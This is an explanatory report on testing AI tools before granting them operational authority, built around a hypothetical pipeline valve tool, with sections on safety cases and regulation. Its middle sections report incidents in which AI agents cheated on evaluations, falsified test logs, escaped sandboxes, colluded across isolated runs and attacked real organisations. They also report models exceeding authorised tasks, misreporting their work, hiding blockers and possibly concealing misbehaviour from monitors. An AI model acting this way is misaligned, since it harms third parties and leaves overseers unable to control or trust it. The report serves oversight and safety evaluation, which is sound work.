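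METR did not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the general trend and on the model's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. When deciding whether to give a tool authority, the usual rule seems the right starting point, because a tool that passes by cheating has not shown that it can do the job. The company should still report the number of cheating attempts separately, because a tool that edits the test log poses a different kind of danger from one that overlooks a leak.

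METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that training had worked or that the model had become better at hiding it. METR says outsiders cannot determine which by testing a model before release, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

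### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to make the test look like real work. The pipeline company could build its test cases from live records, with their late readings and badly written notes, rather than invent them. But a system that cannot tell a test from real work may also mistake real work for a test, and the consequences are worse if it can reach real equipment.

The company could also slip simulated leaks into the live data at random times, without announcing them, so that the system does not know which events are tests. This requires the same precautions as planting errors to test staff, and those precautions may leave traces that a capable model could detect.

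The company can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in live records. If the tool checks a second sensor before 99% of its recommendations in tests but before only 80% in a silent trial, the tests do not represent its normal behaviour. This comparison works well for things the tool does every day, but not for rare misconduct, or for attacks, which may never have occurred in the live records. Similar rates prove little if the model treats the silent trial as a test too.

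A more direct experiment is to give the system the same cases twice, once with a cue that it is being tested and once without. A difference in behaviour would show that the cue matters. If the behaviour is the same both times, recognising a test may not affect what the system does, or the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

If a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can search it for mentions of a test. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, since such training would pressure them to conceal their intentions. But a model can respond to a test without mentioning it, so the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

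### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
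| When it happened | Hugging Face break-in on 11–13 July | From April | 25–28 July |
| How the testers found out | A security alert on 19 July, then an investigation | A review of old test records from 23 July | A security alert on 28 July |
| When they stopped the tests | 20 July | 23 July | Within an hour of the alert |

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server. They exploited a flaw in that server to get online and then broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

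Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated independently (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

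Better protection of the answers might be enough to fix the problem, but only if the agents were after the answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI apparently did not have.

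In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified entries on a small scale. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they may have missed other cases. The company's pipeline tool should not be able to write to the record that evaluators use to judge it.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An agent that keeps working on an insoluble task has a growing incentive to try something outside the rules. Checking that a test can be passed within the rules is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to make scoring accurate.

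Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and did not act on others. According to OpenAI's own account, agents were leaving notes for one another in May and had reached the internet by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought down the package server. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were online again through another flaw.

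*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It found six runs in which a model had gained access to the systems of real organisations, with three organisations affected in total. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside test provider had left the connection open.

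The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real, but talked itself out of the idea, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign of staging.
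- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In these cases the models mistook real systems for a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of how they began, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the system was real. The low count is not very reassuring, because Anthropic does not state how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. Six in 141,006 is therefore not the rate at which models misbehave when they have the opportunity.

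AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

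Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, and AISI used it in 43 runs in total. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left online. In some runs the instructions had also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. For both reasons, these figures do not show that the model misbehaves a fifth of the time. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

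### What a test environment needs

Testers should try to break out of the test environment before they put the system in it. Anthropic and its test provider believed that the test machines had no outside connection, and a simple attempt to reach a website from them could have shown otherwise. OpenAI had blocked the direct route but left open a shared service that led outside. If the pipeline company connects its tool to a test rig, engineers should try to reach a live valve controller from the rig by every route they can think of, including the servers that supply updates. They should try again whenever the network changes, and clear the rig between runs so that the system cannot leave anything for the next run.

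Written limits also help. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were off limits. But AISI warns that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries, and the company should not rely on instructions where it can physically disconnect the network.

Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring, after three days of activity. It is now building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but OpenAI reached that conclusion about an incident it already understood, and detecting a new one is much harder.

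OpenAI found in June that an alert is of little use if nobody acts on it. Under its new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This is a sensible default because stopping a test, unlike shutting down the live pipeline, usually only causes a delay. On the rig, one named person should be able to cut the power to the valve motors with a switch that the tool cannot operate, and should do so whenever in doubt.

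Finally, the testers need to tell anyone their test may have harmed. Anthropic contacted the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and might otherwise never have changed their stolen passwords. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the people they had approached. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. The pipeline company should have the telephone numbers of the operators at either end of its line before the first test, because a false command that escapes from the rig could reach their valves within seconds.

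## Making the case for promotion

After its silent trial, advisory trial, rig tests and red-team exercise, the pipeline company still has to decide whether to let its tool close a valve. In many safety-critical industries, organisations justify such a decision in a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Project Bluebird's assurance case for its digital twin has the same structure, with a main claim that depends on smaller ones.

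### The parts of a safety case

The company first states exactly what authority it wants to grant. "Control of the valves" is too vague, because authority has several dimensions, such as which valves, how many at once and with whose approval. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ranks one grant of authority below another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. Permission to close one valve without approval therefore ranks neither above nor below permission to close ten with approval. A company that moves from the second arrangement to the first still has to justify removing the approval, even if the change seems cautious.

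The company next states the operating envelope and the tolerable harm. The tolerable harm should be a figure that a named manager signs before seeing any results. The company then lists the hazards. Most will be familiar from the stress tests, but the promotion can create new ones. For example, operators may stop watching a section once the tool controls it.

For each hazard, the company claims that it is under control and attaches the evidence. It also records the claim's *defeaters*, the facts that would make the claim fail. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is invalid from evidence that is valid but no longer applies. For example, a silent trial may have been sound when it was run but be weak evidence about the tool after the company replaces its flow meters. Shajari has tested the wider scheme only with a simulated broker in one trading setting, but the distinction is useful without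 the rest of the scheme.

Finally, somebody independent of the developer reviews the case. A poor review can be dangerous. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the firm engaged as independent adviser had not checked their work properly.

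A reviewer needs the raw logs, the right to order more tests, and a manager whose bonus does not depend on the launch. Zhao and colleagues recommend separating evidence collection from the judgement of outcomes, and reporting any incidents that the evaluators excluded. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, a review board decides whether a system may advance. The paper claims that its framework is plausible and ready for controlled evaluation, but not that it works in production.

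### A short case for one class of valve

The company wants to let the tool close any of twelve remotely operated valves without approval. The valves are all on rural sections that have a parallel line. The tool could close only one valve at a time and could not reopen it. The envelope covers flows between 200 and 900 cubic metres an hour, with readings no more than ten seconds old. The parallel line must be open, and two independent sensors must both indicate a leak. The company will tolerate two needless closures a year across the twelve valves. It will not accept a design in which a closure can cut off a customer or push the pressure above the pipe's rated limit.

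| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool makes fewer than two needless closures a year | In a silent trial with the two-sensor rule, it issued no closing command in 3,600 harmless events | The sensors share a power supply, or the developer changed the tool after the trial |
| A closure cannot burst the pipe | The valve motors are geared to take at least 90 seconds, and engineers measured the surge at three valves | A replacement motor closes faster |
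| No customer loses supply | A separate interlock blocks the command if the parallel line is shut | A maintenance crew bypasses the interlock, or the parallel line is too small for winter demand |
| An intruder cannot use the tool to cause serious harm | The red team failed to trigger a closure by forging one sensor's readings, and the motor gearing and interlock work whatever the tool does | An attacker controls both sensors and the interlock |
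| Staff still find leaks that the tool misses | In the advisory trial, evaluators suppressed some alarms and counted how many simulated leaks staff noticed | Staff stop watching once the tool acts alone |

The twelve sections produce about 200 harmless events and one leak a month. If the tool closed a valve after every alarm, its 2% false-alarm rate would cause 48 needless closures a year. The two-sensor rule has to prevent at least 46 of them to keep the total to two a year, or one in 1,200 harmless events. By the zero-failure rule, the company needs about 3,600 harmless events without a wrong command to show that the rate is lower than this, which takes 18 months.

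Showing that the tool misses fewer than 1% of leaks on these sections would take about 25 years. The company can avoid that because it is requesting only that the tool be allowed to close valves. When the tool misses a leak, the control room should be no worse off than before.

That argument depends on the last row of the table, which is the weakest. In the earlier worked example, staff noticed only one of ten suppressed alarms. A result like that would be enough to defeat the claim, and promotion would give staff another reason to pay less attention. The company could respond by keeping its old leak detector in service with a separate alarm and rewriting the claim to rely on that detector.

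Bursts and lost supply are too serious and too rare for a trial to rule out, so the company relies on motor gearing and an interlock to guard against them. Its safety claims about both hazards therefore depend little on the tool's accuracy.

### Evidence grades

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting in which it arose. Applied to the pipeline, their five grades look like this:

| Grade | Setting | On the pipeline | What it leaves open |
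|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An untested design | A proposal for the valve tool | Whether it works |
| E1 | Benchmarks and planted faults | Simulated leaks on a rig | How it handles faults that arise naturally |
| E2 | Replay of real incidents | Last year's readings, replayed | How it performs without hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, silent trial or deployment | The silent and advisory trials | Whether outcomes improve |
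| E4 | A controlled live comparison that measures recovery and side effects | The tool closes valves in randomly chosen weeks | How it performs under other conditions |

Their rule limits claims about a system to what the highest setting it has been tested in can support. The rule applies to each component separately. If a company has deployed a program that collects logs, but the language model that interprets them has been tested only offline, the diagnosis keeps its offline grade. Likewise, years of reliable service from the valve motors provide no evidence about whether the tool is right to close a valve.

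A grade limits what a company may claim, but it does not show that the claim is true. It reflects neither the number of cases nor the result, so a system that failed a controlled comparison would still have E4 evidence. E3 is especially broad, since it includes both a study of five incidents and eleven months of routine operation. For some claims, a lower grade is the best available because collecting stronger evidence would be too dangerous, as it would be if improving on E1 meant rupturing a live pipe.

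The audit covered 22 language-model systems: 14 advisers, six read-only investigators and two able to make changes. One system writes scripts for changing servers, but it counts as an adviser because its evaluators tested the scripts without giving it authority to run them on a live service. None of the 22 works at the level where a person approves each limited action, although many schemes treat that as the natural step before a system acts alone.

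Of these systems, only Nissist and STRATUS can make changes. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and passing the rest to engineers. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents (E3), and does not include an analysis of rollback. STRATUS repairs cloud services in interactive benchmarks (E1) and can undo its changes. Its guarantee against making things worse assumes, among other things, that nothing else is changing the service at the same time and that undoing a change restores the earlier state. The last assumption does not hold for a pipeline, because reopening a valve does not undo a pressure surge.

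Neither system has E4 evidence. Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in the literature they reviewed, for Narya, an older system without a language model. Narya predicts failures in cloud computing and chooses preventive actions from a short list, and its developers measured the outcomes over fifteen months. Companies may have unpublished results for newer systems, but a buyer cannot put those in a safety case.

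The six read-only investigators also need a case for promotion. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* explains that an AI-written query can expose private data, run up costs or mislead an analyst even if it changes nothing.

Less evidence is available for higher levels of authority because testing an action in live operation exposes the operation to the mistakes being studied. The company seems to need E4 evidence before it can grant authority, but it can't get that evidence without granting authority. It can resolve this by making a separate case for a small trial, arguing that the harm would be tolerable even if the tool performed badly. Suppose it lets the tool control one valve for three months. Even if the two-sensor rule were useless, a valve with a twelfth of the 48 yearly false alarms, or four a year, would close needlessly about once in that time.

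Zhao and colleagues list six questions to settle before anyone raises a system's authority. For the valve request, the answers might be:

1. *Which equipment and period does each claim rest on?* Every leak report names its two sensors and the minutes of readings it used.
2. *Which tools can the system call?* It can read the sensors and send a closing command.
3. *Which calls change anything?* Only the closing command does.
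4. *How does the system express uncertainty or decline to decide?* It sends "undecided" to the control room. The log keeps this separate from a timeout, a distinction that Shahid and colleagues also require in their protocol.
5. *What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?* Flow past the valve must stop and pressure upstream must settle within five minutes, or the control room takes over. The valve's own "closed" signal is not enough.
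6. *Which test setting supports the requested authority?* The company has a silent trial, rig tests and three months of live use at one valve.

The questions are practical, but they don't cover how much harm is tolerable or how many cases are enough, so the company has to decide those separately.

### Gates fixed in advance

A *gate* is a condition that a system must meet whatever its other results. The company writes its gates down before the trials start. For the valve request, the gates and some invented results might be:

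| Gate | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum exposure | 3,600 harmless events, with at least 250 at each valve | 3,710, with at least 262 at each |
| Severe errors | No needless closing command | None |
| Each subgroup | The right valve closed in at least 57 of 60 simulated leaks in each of four flow ranges | 49 at the lowest flows, 60 in each other range |
| Stress test | No closure in 500 runs with faulty sensors and no leak | None |
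| Rehearsed rollback | The night shift takes over and restores flow within 15 minutes, with the main data link down | 11 minutes |

The exposure count has to include events on which the tool declined to decide. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can otherwise appear more accurate by attempting only the easy cases.

The tool closed the right valve in 229 of 240 runs (95.4%) across all four flow ranges. That exceeds a pass mark of 95% for the average, but at low flow the tool closed the right valve in only 82% of runs. Its perfect record at higher flows doesn't protect people who live near a leak at low flow. The company's claim that the tool works throughout its operating envelope is therefore false.

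The company can improve the tool and test it again, or remove low flows from the request. Removing them is fair here because the company defined the four ranges before seeing the results. If it redrew the boundaries afterward, it could probably find an envelope in which almost any tool looked good.

A good average helps even less when one claim depends on another. Suppose the night shift had failed to regain control. The company was willing to tolerate two needless closures a year because staff could soon restore the flow. Without a working rollback, it no longer knows how much harm each closure would do, so the low number of closures can't make up for the failure.

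A gate may block a tool that would do more good than harm overall. The company should deal with this possibility when it sets the pass marks, because once the results are in, everybody knows which trade-off would let the tool pass. It might decide, for example, to accept four needless closures a year in return for a faster response to leaks.

A good tool can also fail a gate by chance. A tool that closes the right valve 98% of the time in every flow range would pass in any one range about 97% of the time, but in all four only about 88% of the time. If its true rate were 95% in every range, it would pass all four only about 18% of the time. The company should reserve gates for errors it could not accept, and run enough tests at each one.

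Zhao and colleagues also suggest penalising an unjustified attempt to change something more heavily than a redundant query. This is a good way to compare tools, but under any total score, enough good investigations could still outweigh one unauthorised command.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a refused promotion

OpenAI refused a promotion of this kind in 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, to handle harder tasks with less human help.

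Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on reporting its work.

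Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI did not let this offset the failures, which seems right, because an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its actions is more dangerous if it is also more persistent.

It is harder to judge how firm the bar was, because Jain spoke of a trade-off without giving a threshold and OpenAI was judging its own model. Results for the previous version show why outside tests matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations of a software supply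 chain. The tests differ, so both results may be correct, but a safety case that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have omitted AISI's finding.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says it is investigating the cause of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

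OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra on two points, one of which was how it reported its work. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse on a measure of reporting than the version customers already had. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report its work better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it met the same standard or OpenAI lowered the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. As thezvi argues, steady scores are a bad sign if the tests are becoming more misleading.

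### Human baseline or absolute standard

Suppose control-room staff make three needless closures a year at the twelve valves. A human baseline would allow the tool three as well, whereas the safety case sets an absolute limit of two. The argument for the baseline is that it compares the tool with what would happen otherwise. If the company rejects a tool that makes 2.5 needless closures a year, the valves stay under the control of staff who make three.

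However, a tool and staff with the same average error rate can have very different worst days. Staff make their mistakes at different times and for different reasons, but a faulty update could make the tool close one valve after another at all twelve sites. Shajari adds that organisations trust people with authority partly because professional duty, supervision and the fear of losing their jobs restrain them. An agent has none of these restraints, so the company has to build replacements, such as a limit on closures per day.

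A human baseline is reasonable for frequent errors that staff can correct. For irreversible harm, the company also needs an absolute limit, because a tool could match a poor human record and still burst pipes too often. If staff already exceed that limit, rejecting the tool is not enough, and the company also has to make the present operation safer.

### The harm of waiting and the harm of early release

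Every month of testing prolongs whatever harm the existing arrangement does. Kalra and Groves made this argument for driverless cars in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing the cars at 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled.

A simplified calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the tool is worse than the present arrangement. A good tool brings a benefit *b* each year, and a bad one does harm *h* each year until the company notices and withdraws it, after *D* years. If further testing would take *T* years, releasing the tool now is better on average when

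$$(1-q)\,b\,T > q\,h\,D$$

Suppose *q* is 10% and *T* is 18 months. If the company would also need 18 months to notice a bad tool in service, early release is better as long as *h* is less than nine times *b*. If it would notice within three months, early release is better as long as *h* is less than 54 times *b*. Quick detection therefore strengthens the case for early release, but only for errors that give some warning, because a tool that will burst a pipe once in five years will probably look fine for its first three months.

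The value of *q* is also disputable. Kalra herself had shown with Paddock that test-driving alone cannot establish before release that a car is safer than a human driver, so "10% safer" may be only a hope. The people who estimate *q* often profit from an early release, while those who live beside the pipe bear much of the risk. The formula also omits the possibility that a bad accident will turn the public against better tools that come later.

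There is little reason to hurry with the twelve valves. If staff close a valve within ten minutes and the tool would take two, a year's delay means about eight extra minutes of leakage on each of a dozen leaks. A clinic with nobody to read its scans has a much stronger argument for accepting a tool early.

### Advisory mode as a stage or a permanent arrangement

Some systems are meant to stay in advisory mode, though developers often describe it as a stage on the way to autonomy. In LLexus, one of the six read-only investigators, an agent guides the response to an incident and a person makes every change. Its developers treat the human decision as a fixed part of the design.

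The case for keeping an AI system in advisory mode is strongest where a mistake is irreversible and staff have time to check the advice. One example is closing a main-line valve to stop a slow seep. An operator can compare the readings, phone a crew and ask whether a contractor is digging nearby, and a delay of twenty minutes does little harm.

Keeping an AI system in advisory mode permanently works badly when operators can't meaningfully check its advice. During a rupture, an operator with thirty seconds to respond can do little except accept or ignore what the tool recommends. Staff may also lack the knowledge to recognise its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone. In such cases, keeping a human in charge gives the company someone to blame without much added protection, and automatic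 action with physical limits may be safer.

Advisory mode therefore needs its own safety case, including a measured rate at which staff catch planted errors and a date for measuring it again. Zhao and colleagues expect AI systems to be given higher authority through many narrow permissions, rather than one system becoming a general operator. For example, the pipeline tool could close the twelve rural valves by itself but remain an adviser on the main line for as long as the company uses it.

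## What regulators and standards require

The pipeline company chose its own pass marks for the twelve valves and judged the results itself. In some other industries, a company must also convince a public authority. The rules for industrial plants, aircraft, medical devices, road vehicles and AI systems in the European Union differ in which trials they require, what evidence they specify and whether they are binding, but they seldom state how well a system must perform.

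### Industrial plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC fits the pipeline most closely. After the rig and hardware-in-the-loop tests described earlier, an operator may move an AI system into production for further tests, but only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. The agencies don't define "sufficient" or specify a number of cases, length of trial or error rate.

A hypothetical example in the guidance sets no numerical limits on false alarms or missed failures. An operator is considering an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness, and the system may not push data traffic above 80% of the network's capacity. But the example requires only that false alarms be "rare" and that failure detection be "reliable", so a system could meet every numerical target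 while missing one dangerous failure in five.

The guidance is firmer about control. Operators should limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where a system changes control logic, they should require a person to step in at certain points, for example when another sensor gives a conflicting reading. They should also set their own thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation.

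The strongest statement is the warning from CISA and ASD's ACSC, quoted earlier, against letting large language models make safety decisions. The agencies explain that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They expect predictive models to run close to the equipment and language models to run mostly in business systems, on data exported from the plant. A language model that summarises maintenance notes would therefore be acceptable in principle, but it would still need testing because the agencies also warn that false information can lead operators into unsafe conditions.

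All of this is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards mainly suit ordinary information technology, so an operator who wants a stricter definition of "sufficient" will not easily find one elsewhere.

### Aviation

EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, distinguishes three levels of AI:

| Level | What the system does | Equivalent on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
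| 1: assistance | Supports a person, who decides | The tool recommends closing a valve |
| 2: cooperation and collaboration | Works with a person, and can take decisions under that person's oversight | The tool closes a valve while an operator watches |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with the person at a distance or absent | The tool runs an unattended section at night |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that Level 1 has two parts, general assistance (1A) and help with decision-making (1B). Advisory mode corresponds to 1B. Although the levels resemble the ladder of authority, they classify systems by intended use, and a developer does not have to run a system at Level 1 before applying for Level 2.

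EASA is still turning this scheme into rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 appears only in a draft concept paper, on which EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

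Until the new rules take effect, existing ones apply, including the requirement that a catastrophic failure of an airliner system occur less than once per billion flight hours, a rate too low to verify by testing. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and calls for additional evidence where AI affects safety.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and asks for more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. Its guidance *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation* (2017) calls for evidence that the software's output has a real connection with the patient's condition, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it serves its purpose in the intended patients.

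The third part does not have to come from a live trial. Many devices reach the market because the company shows they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2020. For 126 devices, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which use data from past patients. The kidney model's first test was also retrospective, and it missed the fault that the silent trial exposed.

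The evidence can be much stronger for a new device that acts alone. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of software that detects eye damage from diabetes without a specialist reading the images. The trial enrolled 900 patients in primary care clinics and set pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. However, the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true value below the pass mark. Whether a device passes can therefore depend on whether the rule applies its pass mark to the measured result or to the lower end of the interval.

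Some advisory software is exempt from FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians may not count as a medical device if the clinicians can check the reasons for its advice and need not rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that people who can check advice will do so, and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that.

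The FDA has also addressed how evidence carries over from one version to the next. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

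For the pipeline tool, a plan might allow the developer to retrain the model after the company replaces its flow meters. The new version would have to find at least 285 of 300 leaks recorded with the new meters, close no valve in 500 rig tests with faulty sensors, and run silently for a month. The old results would not automatically carry over, but because the plan sets the tests in advance, the developer could not choose an easier one after seeing how the new version performed. Such a plan should keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not normally use one to turn an advisory system into one that acts alone.

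### Road vehicles

UL 4600 is a US standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Koopman, the safety specialist quoted earlier, led the drafting. The developer writes a safety case, and the standard lists what it must address, such as sensor failures, unusual road users and poor maintenance. Assessors independent of the developer check the case. UL 4600 sets no minimum test mileage or maximum crash rate, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it.

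The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulations on automated driving in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted twice on the same requirements, because they belong to two different agreements:

- Countries in the 1958 agreement, including Japan and those of the EU, adopted a binding regulation. A vehicle approved in one of them can be sold in the others without further checks. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185.
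- The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement for a *global technical regulation*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this as a non-binding template that each country may turn into its own law. In May 2026 the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

Reports disagree about when the new global rules for driverless vehicles take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would take effect in roughly one month, while an official of the responsible working party, quoted by CTV News, expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185 because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object, so the regulation was probably not yet in force in early October 2026.

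A manufacturer will have to test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible. It will also have to submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after release. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, though the draft set no single "bright-line performance metric", according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

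This benchmark is stricter than one based on the average driver, but less definite. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers explain how they determine it and does not favour any approach. One manufacturer might simulate an attentive driver with a certain reaction time, and another might use the crash records of selected drivers. Suppose drunk or distracted people drive 10% of the miles and have half of the crashes. Everyone else then has a crash rate of 0.5/0.9, or about 56% of the average. A fleet with 40% fewer crashes than average would have a rate of 60%, which is still slightly higher than that of the careful drivers.

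The EU already had binding rules for some fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable use. A footnote in the original version suggests a limit of one death in ten million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

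Under the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that figure. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Manufacturers could not drive that far before release, so they would have to support most of the claim with simulation and argument.

The same regulation contains other numbers that are easy to test. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is greater than

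$$t = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where *v* is the speed at which the two are closing, β is how hard the automated vehicle can brake, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time it needs to reach full braking. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, *t* is 1.41 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which has to brake more gently, it is 3.05 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

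### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many industries, and its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, so a leak detector on a European gas pipeline would probably count as high-risk even if it only gave advice.

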